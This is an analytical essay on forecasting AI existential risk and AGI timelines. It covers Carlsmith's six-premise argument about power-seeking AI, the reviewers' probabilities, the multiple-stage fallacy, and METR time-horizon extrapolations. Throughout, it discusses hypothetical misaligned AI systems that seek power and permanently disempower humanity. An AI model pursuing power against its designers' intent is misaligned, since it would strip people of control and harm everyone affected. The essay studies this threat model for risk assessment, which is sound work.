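| How much likelier the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't | Starting from 0.5% | Starting from 12% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.5% | 12% | 12 |
| 10 times | 5% | 59% | 54 |
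| 100 times | 34% | 93% | 59 |
| 1,000 times | 84% | 99% | 15 |

Moderately strong evidence for AGI by 2036 makes the choice of reference class matter more, at least in percentage points. Both forecasters start out thinking AGI by then is unlikely, but after seeing the evidence, one thinks it probable and the other doesn't. Only overwhelming evidence brings their estimates back together. Evidence against AGI doesn't need to be as strong to do this. If the evidence is ten times as likely to appear when AGI isn't coming by 2036 as when it is, the two estimates fall to 0.05% and 1.4%, and few decisions would depend on the difference.

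The table also assumes that both forecasters agree on how strong the evidence is. In 2026, laboratory leaders and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could see the same AI systems, yet their dates for AGI were about two decades apart. Their definitions differ, but a gap that large suggests they also disagree about how much evidence those systems provide. A forecaster who thinks AI still lacks something essential will treat an impressive result as weak evidence, so they can start from Davidson's highest prior and still expect a long wait.

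## Splitting a risk into steps

Davidson's report estimated when AGI might arrive. A risk estimate also has to cover what happens afterwards, and no reference class covers the whole sequence of events. Analysts therefore often split the risk into steps, estimate each step and combine the results. This method, called decomposition, replaces one hard question with several easier ones, but the analyst has to choose the steps.

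The calculation depends on whether the disaster requires every step or only one. If it requires ten things to happen, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If any one of ten independent events could cause the disaster, and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

The same beliefs can be set out as requirements for ruin or as requirements for survival. If ruin needs six things to go wrong, preventing any one of them is enough to avoid it. Anyone who answers consistently gets the same risk from both forms. But suppose someone knows little about any of the steps and writes 50% for each. The risk then comes to 1.6% if the analyst has listed six requirements for ruin, and 98.4% if the analyst has listed six requirements for survival.

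### Carlsmith's six premises

The most widely discussed decomposition of AI risk is Carlsmith's (2021) *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, from Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. If their goals differ from what their designers intended, they might seek power because it helps with almost any goal. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

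| Premise | Probability | Running product | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems that don't plan may do most of the work |
| Alignment difficulty: safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training against visible power-seeking may work |
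| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller accidents may prompt a response in time |
| Disempowerment: almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may regain control after the first disasters |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems may create a good future |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that break one of the premises. He called the figure unstable. Low inputs gave about 1% and high inputs about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Small changes to every step can change the product a lot. For example, six steps at 61% each give about 5%, while six at 68% give about 10%.

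In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The revised report keeps the original six probabilities next to the new total, so readers can't tell which steps changed. The last four of the original probabilities multiply to 10%, which is the risk they imply once such systems are feasible and companies have strong reasons to build them.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign probabilities to the same six premises. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked only for a "loose sense" of their views, because the claims were imprecise. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects 12 of the responses, mostly from philosophers and people who work on AI safety.

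| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | Over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
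| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | No answer | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Over 99% | 50% | No answer | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
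| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

(Soares's total comes from a version with three steps. The six probabilities in the table are off-the-cuff figures that he gave separately.)

The lowest total is about one in five million, and the highest is nearly four million times that. Much of the gap comes from the tiny probabilities that the philosopher David Thorstad gave to alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Without Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist, the totals still range from 0.4% to over 77%.

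Moderate disagreements about each step can produce a gap that large. Kokotajlo's probabilities are higher than Garfinkel's by a factor of 2.6 for timelines, 1.1 for incentives, 5 for alignment difficulty, 1.8 for high-impact failures, 3.2 for disempowerment and 1.3 for catastrophe. Multiplied together, these factors make Kokotajlo's product 108 times Garfinkel's.

Eight reviewers other than Soares and Thorstad answered every question. Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities gives a total risk estimate, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about a quarter of the variation in these totals, measured in orders of magnitude. Timelines account for a fifth, high-impact failures for a sixth and the final premise for a tenth. Reviewers' probabilities for the incentives premise ranged from 50% to 90%, but it accounts for almost none of the variation because reviewers with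 high totals did not consistently give it higher probabilities.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters the same questions. They worked alone in September 2022 and then discussed the questions as a team with other superforecasters. The right-hand column shows the group's final medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
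| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice his figure. Their medians for the remaining premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The superforecasters thus expected dangerous systems to be feasible and hard to align, but expected people to contain the damage. Similarly, in the survey that followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, most of the gap between superforecasters and experts remained when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive.

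Part of the gap comes from disagreement over whether permanent rule by AI would be an existential catastrophe. That question is partly moral, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't qualify anyone to answer it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky argues that this kind of calculation can make almost anything look unlikely. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

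An event with a 2% chance sometimes happens, so the result alone proves little. Yudkowsky had a better test because he was writing after Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky's first explanation is that people forget to condition each step on the earlier ones. A candidate who has won four difficult stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the estimated chance of winning the next should go up. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate who would win each stage with probability 90%, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one who would win each with probability 40%. With no other information, his chance of winning any single stage is 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of winning all six is 11%, about seven times the result of multiplying six 50%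 chances together. After four wins he is probably the strong candidate, and his chance of winning the last two is 72%, close to the markets' estimate.

The multiplication rule is correct, since the chance that several things all happen equals the product of their conditional probabilities. The difficulty is psychological. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

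Two of the superforecasters may have had trouble with the conditions in Carlsmith's premises. One gave probabilities that multiply to 0.007% but a total of 5%, and the other gave probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%. Each total matches the forecaster's answer for disempowerment, so both may have read that question as asking for its overall chance.

Yudkowsky also says that people leave out other routes to the same outcome and avoid extreme probabilities. Avoiding probabilities near 100% matters most in a long chain. A reader of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* pointed out that someone could add dozens of trivial conditions, such as that the vacuum of space has not decayed. A forecaster who gives ten of these only 99% each will lower the estimate by about a tenth for no good reason. Forecasters also avoid probabilities near zero, which raises the estimate.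 Another reader of the reviews laughed at Thorstad's very low total and told people to practise calibration, although no rule of probability forbids a number that low.

Yudkowsky named an estimate by Jeff Kaufman as an especially bad example of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman had listed the steps needed for cryonics, the freezing of people after death, to lead to their revival, and had given each step a probability. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that every probability was conditional on the earlier steps and that no alternative route was likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough. He accepted that it is hard to imagine several successes in a row, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure.

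Kaufman also defended the method in general. Companies routinely estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who complete each stage of a purchase, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the overall rate. But a shop can count thousands of visitors at each stage and correct its figures. Nobody can do that for human disempowerment, so the method's success in sales is weak evidence that people can estimate the steps by judgement.

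### Chains for survival

Nate Soares applied the criticism to the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He noted that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step in a chain of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. The report's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the step-by-step format.

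Carlsmith had tried to guard against this in an appendix that cuts the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. The appendix also restates the premises as ways humanity could avoid catastrophe, which gives a 95% chance that it does. The agreement is reassuring about his consistency but weak evidence about the method, because he deliberately made the versions agree and was already used to thinking in six steps.

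Soares's figures provide a slightly better check. His three-step version gave 77%. He then guessed at six steps without working backwards from that answer, and they multiplied to 69%. Among other reviewers, Garfinkel's steps gave 0.4%, but he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly because he worried about this fallacy. These cases suggest that long chains give lower answers than people would give directly. There are few of them, though, and the people who report such a difference may not be typical.

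The superforecasters' medians are not good evidence of whether individuals have the bias that Soares described, because medians of separate questions need not multiply to the median total. In May 2023 the medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.2%, below the median total of 1%, which is consistent with the bias. But in the first round the medians for the premises multiplied to 0.9%, above the median total of 0.3%.

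Soares objected that in the appendix's positive version, humanity still survives if any one premise fails. He wanted analysts to also write a chain for survival, in which failing any one requirement leads to ruin. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone might assign these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

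Carlsmith answered that people might survive without meeting all three requirements. For example, a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 50% chance even when at least one requirement is missing, the chance of survival in Soares's example rises from 22.5% to 61%. Similarly, in the original chain, a 5% chance of catastrophe in worlds where at least one of the six premises is false raises the total from 5% to 10%. Carlsmith thought the chance in those worlds was lower, because nearly every story of AI takeover includes the later premises.

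He also argued that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you has several parts, and a good estimate should separate them. He warned in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. An analyst therefore has to look at how the world works to decide where to divide a claim. Soares accepted that some arguments have this form and some don't, but he thought survival was the outcome that needed more things to go right.

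They disagreed partly about whether a limited disaster would give people a chance to recover. Soares expected few AI systems to be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. He also doubted that governments would learn from such a disaster, given how little they had done about biological risks after COVID-19. Carlsmith found the second point fairly compelling, but thought that a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. He considered raising his probability for disempowerment to reflect a closer link with high-impact failures. Splitting the argument into steps helped them find a specific disagreement behind the difference between 5% and 77%.

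Other authors divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) adds a precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and can tell training from deployment. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, sort possible futures by whether AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives, whether it takes over major decisions, whether its goals fit human flourishing, and whether a misaligned system causes extinction at once or later. They expect some form of takeover once such AI exists, because competition will push people to hand over decisions. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they say the total risk must be higher than the risk they analyse.

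Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject a single multiplication for this reason. They separate misaligned systems, harmful human use, organisational failure and reckless competition, each of which may need its own chain of steps. They give no probability, and anyone calculating one would have to avoid counting the same disaster twice, since a reckless company might also release a misaligned system. With two routes that each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 19% if they are independent but only 10% if they always occur together.

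The 2023 article *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns the six premises into a computer model and reports a discussion of the same problem. The participants thought the original chain leaned towards optimism, but didn't want to replace it with one that leaned towards pessimism. They recommended giving equal weight to the model's estimate and to outside evidence, such as market interest rates.

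### How detail changes a judgement

Psychologists have tested whether splitting an event changes how likely it seems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram of possible causes of a failure, for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many of every 100 failures would fall under each branch, and assigned an average of 7.8 to "all other problems".

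A second group saw the diagram without the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to 46.8%, based on the first group's answers. The second group gave it only 14%. They had largely overlooked the missing causes, and experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) found the same pattern for causes of death in the United States. One group of students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Another group gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, a total of 73%. The correct figure was above 90%, so in this case the added detail improved the estimate.

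Tversky and Koehler explained such results with support theory, which says that people judge descriptions of events. Each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Unpacking a description into named parts usually increases its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities or make those possibilities more vivid. Suppose AI disaster has a support of 1 and safety a support of 9, so disaster seems 10% likely. If listing ways AI could go wrong doubles the support for disaster, the estimate rises to 2/11, or 18%. If listing ways people could prevent disaster doubles the support for safety instead, the estimate falls to 1/19, or 5%.

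Each premise in the six-step argument prompts the reader to think of a way disaster could be avoided, so the theory predicts a lower estimate than a direct question would produce. A catalogue of AI threats should raise the estimate. The experiments don't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because that depends on what the reader already knows. A reader unaware of real dangers needs the catalogue, while someone who has read only about dangers needs to consider how disaster could be avoided.

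Forecasters can catch the worst inconsistencies by adding up their own answers. Kaufman's example is someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, and also gives 50% each to war with Russia and war with China. Those answers are consistent only if war with either country always means war with both.

### Probabilities and distributions

Forecasters can also enter a range for each step instead of a single number, and this can change the result a lot. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why we see no alien civilisations, gives a simplified example. Nine conditions must hold for a star to have a civilisation, and each has a probability of 10%, so the chance per star is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we should expect 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is almost impossible. But if each probability could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, with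 all values equally likely, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%. The average is still 100, but a few very crowded galaxies account for much of it.

In *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, Froolow (2022) applied this method to Carlsmith's premises. He collected many people's probabilities for each premise and repeatedly drew combinations of them at random. Most combinations gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one, so he argued that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

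The comparison with aliens is imperfect because the chance of an empty galaxy depends on the whole distribution, while the chance of a single catastrophe depends only on the average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. We probably live in a low-risk world, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 5.9%, which is the number a government should use. The distribution is still useful for deciding what to study, since most of the danger comes from the high-risk world and research might reveal whether we are in it.

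If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so using distributions doesn't change the average risk. Independence is doubtful, because people who expect alignment to be hard also tend to expect society to respond badly. Drawing each step's probability separately mixes one person's pessimistic estimates with another's optimistic ones. Carlsmith tried sampling from ranges and noted that it missed some of these correlations.

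The published reviews show the effect. Nine reviewers answered all six questions, and the table below combines their answers in four ways.

| Method | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Multiply each reviewer's steps, then take the ordinary average | 11% |
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's steps, then take the median | 3.5% |
| Multiply each reviewer's steps, then take the geometric mean | 1.2% |

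Averaging each step first gives the same result as the average of many independent random draws. It halves the estimate because it no longer keeps each reviewer's answers together. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high probabilities for almost every step, and together they account for nearly three-quarters of the 11%. The geometric mean is instead sensitive to very low estimates, and would be 4.7% rather than 1.2% without Thorstad's. An analyst could therefore report a risk of 1% or 11% from the same nine reviews.

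## Choosing a trend and a model

The first of Carlsmith's six premises is a timeline, and forecasters now mostly base timelines on measured trends in what AI systems can do. The forecaster still has to choose what to measure, which curve to draw, and how high the curve must go before AI counts as having arrived, even though extending a line through published measurements sounds less open to choice than picking a reference class.

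The best-documented example is the timeline model that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The project has revised it several times since, usually explaining what changed and by how much.

### METR's time horizon

Most of these forecasts extend a measure that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on about half its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

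METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work, which requires knowledge of the project and often has no automatic test of success.

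OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The interval is wide because METR had few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). Since May 2026, METR has labelled measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

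In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that AI did worse on work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

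The speed of the trend depends on the period the analyst looks at. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon must double 7.4 times to grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours. It would reach that length in late 2028 at the 2025 pace and in spring 2030 at the long-run pace. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon matters nearly as much. At the 2025 pace, starting from 66 hours gives the end of 2027, and starting from 5.3 hours gives spring 2029.

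The doubling time is robust once the period is fixed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about five months of progress at the 2025 pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

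### Exponential and superexponential growth

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known publication, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland, who co-wrote the story, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. A supporting forecast estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to replace an AI company's programmers and work far faster than they do.

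The simpler of the forecast's two models extended METR's 80% horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland and his co-forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, gave substantial weight both to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, and to what they called superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

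The second assumption leads to an unusual curve. Let *H*₀ be the starting horizon, *T*₀ the first doubling time and *α* the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The doublings take *T*₀, *T*₀(1 − *α*), *T*₀(1 − *α*)² and so on, so the first *n* of them take

*t* = *T*₀ (1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ) / *α*.

Solving for *n* and substituting it into *H* = *H*₀ × 2ⁿ gives the horizon at time *t*:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*)).

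The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when *α* is 10%, so the horizon goes to infinity as *t* approaches *T*₀/*α* and the bracket shrinks to zero. With the forecast's inputs, this happens after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

| Months from the start | Exponential horizon | Superexponential horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
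| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

After a year, the curves are so close that it would be hard to tell them apart using METR's measurements. Two years later, one gives a task length of a week and a half and the other gives five years.

The shape of the curve also affects how much the other choices matter. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about six weeks of work, while Lifland thought it needed ten years. The exponential curve reaches those horizons in 45 and 73 months, a gap of 28 months. The superexponential curve reaches them in 29 and 37 months, a gap of eight. A forecaster who accepts the superexponential curve can be very unsure what a superhuman coder requires and still feel confident about the date.

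These figures leave out a further acceleration that the forecast added to every curve to account for AI helping with AI research. With this acceleration included, the choice of curve shape still moved the date by 20 months. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median inputs led to a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth.

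### The critique of the forecast

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the forecast and its code. The physicist objected mainly to the superexponential curve. Any growth faster than exponential is superexponential, and the forecasters had given little reason for choosing this particular version. They had also fixed *α* at 10% in every simulation, although it was one of the inputs that affected the result most.

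The physicist fitted two curves to METR's data, which then had only 11 points. One was the forecasters' curve, with *α* at 8.4%. The other also had accelerating growth, but its exponent was a quadratic function of time, so it never reached infinity. Each curve had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted the points about equally well. By 2030, the first curve gave an infinite horizon and the second gave a horizon of a few months.

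The starting value barely matters on the superexponential curve, because *H*₀ does not appear in *T*₀/*α*. A reader reran the forecast with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, about 60 billion times shorter than the real one, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. On the curve alone, with Lifland's ten-year requirement, the change delays arrival by only eight months. The extrapolation therefore uses little information about today's AI, since it gives almost the same date for a system with practically no ability.

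The physicist also asked what could drive the last stretch of the curve, where the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. A company's computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the forecast counted the contribution of AI researchers separately. This is a good objection to the end of the curve, but the forecasters needed the curve only up to a horizon of ten years.

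The forecasters preferred their second model, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had entered by hand, and these differed from the fitted ones.

### The forecasters' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked the physicist, paid a $500 reward for finding the errors, and promised corrections. They agreed that their choice of superexponential function was fairly arbitrary and that a better model would allow for uncertainty about that choice. But they defended the forecast on several grounds.

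They argued that some of the most important influences on AI progress have no good data, and that a forecaster who leaves them out is also making an assumption. Growth might well become easier at long horizons, since going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years probably takes fewer new skills than going from one day to ten. An AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length might have no finite horizon. Given that growth was superexponential, they found the physicist's alternative less plausible than their own curve.

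They also defended entering the RE-Bench dates by hand. An S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling, and the physicist's unrestricted fit put that ceiling near 0.5, even though human reference solutions score 1.0. A forecaster who knows the fitted ceiling is too low has good reason to overrule it.

Lifland first answered that the reader's own test of the starting value moved the median from 2027 to 2035, which was hardly a trivial change. He later accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. He said that if AI had a horizon of nanoseconds, he would think rapid superexponential growth much less likely, so the forecasters had in effect chosen *α* to suit AI's horizon in 2025. This is a fair answer, and it means the model was never meant to work for other starting points, but it also means the date came mostly from a judgement about *α*.

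Last, they argued that the main conclusion still held. A revised version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 25% to 40%. Someone who ruled out inherent superexponential growth would still get more than 10%. Kokotajlo had also moved his forecast later, to 2028, largely because of the modelling, so the model had done more than confirm his views.

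The reply successfully defends the forecasters' central claim that 2027 is a serious possibility, but not their precise dates. Their own figures show that rejecting one curve could cut the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 by more than half, and the data available in 2025 were not enough to determine which curve was right.

### What counts as faster growth

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the record from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity. The trend then sped up. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from threefold before 2024, but expected it to slow again. Companies had rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep increasing it at the same rate once it takes up much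 of their computing budget. Kokotajlo also favoured this explanation in December 2025. The speed-up could therefore be the start of a superexponential curve, a lasting move to a faster exponential, or a temporary boost.

Fast growth in the time horizon could also come partly from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time people need. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the horizon may grow quickly while models pass through the 2-to-30-minute range.

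Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI has a unit that always means the same improvement, whereas one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. A higher score shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better, so the shape of a curve depends on the units. For example, the forecast's superexponential curve becomes a straight line if ability is defined as 1 − (*H*₀/*H*)^0.152, which rises by 1/45 every month. Forecasters can avoid this problem only if they know which value of their measure corresponds to the event they care about, and nobody has yet observed what horizon an AI needs to replace a company's programmers.

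### Five years later, then earlier again

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new model predicts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The new model still extends METR's trend, but it represents computing power, staff and the automation of research in more detail.

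With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the growth of the time horizon | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI helping with AI research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
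| Experiments also require computing power | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than expected. Much of the rest came from correcting the model. The forecasters hadn't realised that the old version assumed software improvements don't get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could replace programmers. The forecasters say that changes to the model moved their views more than the new evidence did, so anyone who had made the later modelling choices in April 2025 could have forecast much of the delay then.

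The shape of the trend still mattered a great deal in the new model. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the forecast for Automated Coder was 2029. When he replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept everything else fixed, the forecast moved to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought it back to 2030.

By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had done well, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months.

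Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that he thought Automated Coder needed from three years to one. No measurement required this change; he made it because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, it alone brings the date forward by about six months. He may well have been right, since using a system can teach a forecaster things that a test doesn't measure. But the horizon of Opus 4.6 had already influenced his estimate of the trend, so the model's performance affected his forecast twice.

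### Extending the speed of coding

The forecasters had wanted a better indicator than the time horizon, and in August 2026 they added two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A speed-up of 2 means programmers produce code twice as fast as they would without AI. The other new indicator was the revenue of the leading AI company.

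The forecasters also published a simple version of the speed-up model. A speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, so the model extrapolates the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 and the level needed for Automated Coder at 20. That difference therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings. He estimated that each doubling takes five months, so the speed-up would reach the required level in 21 months, in May 2028.

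Other inputs in the same publication give quite different dates.

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

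The current speed-up matters most, and it is harder to measure than it sounds. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, and employees of an AI company may overrate its product. When the true value is close to 1, a small error changes the result a lot. In the model, going from 1.04 to 1.08 doubles the gain above 1, just as going from 2 to 3 does.

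The doubling time is uncertain for similar reasons. Reported speed-ups at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model. The two surveys also weren't directly comparable, because the first figure was a median among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who believed growth was slower.

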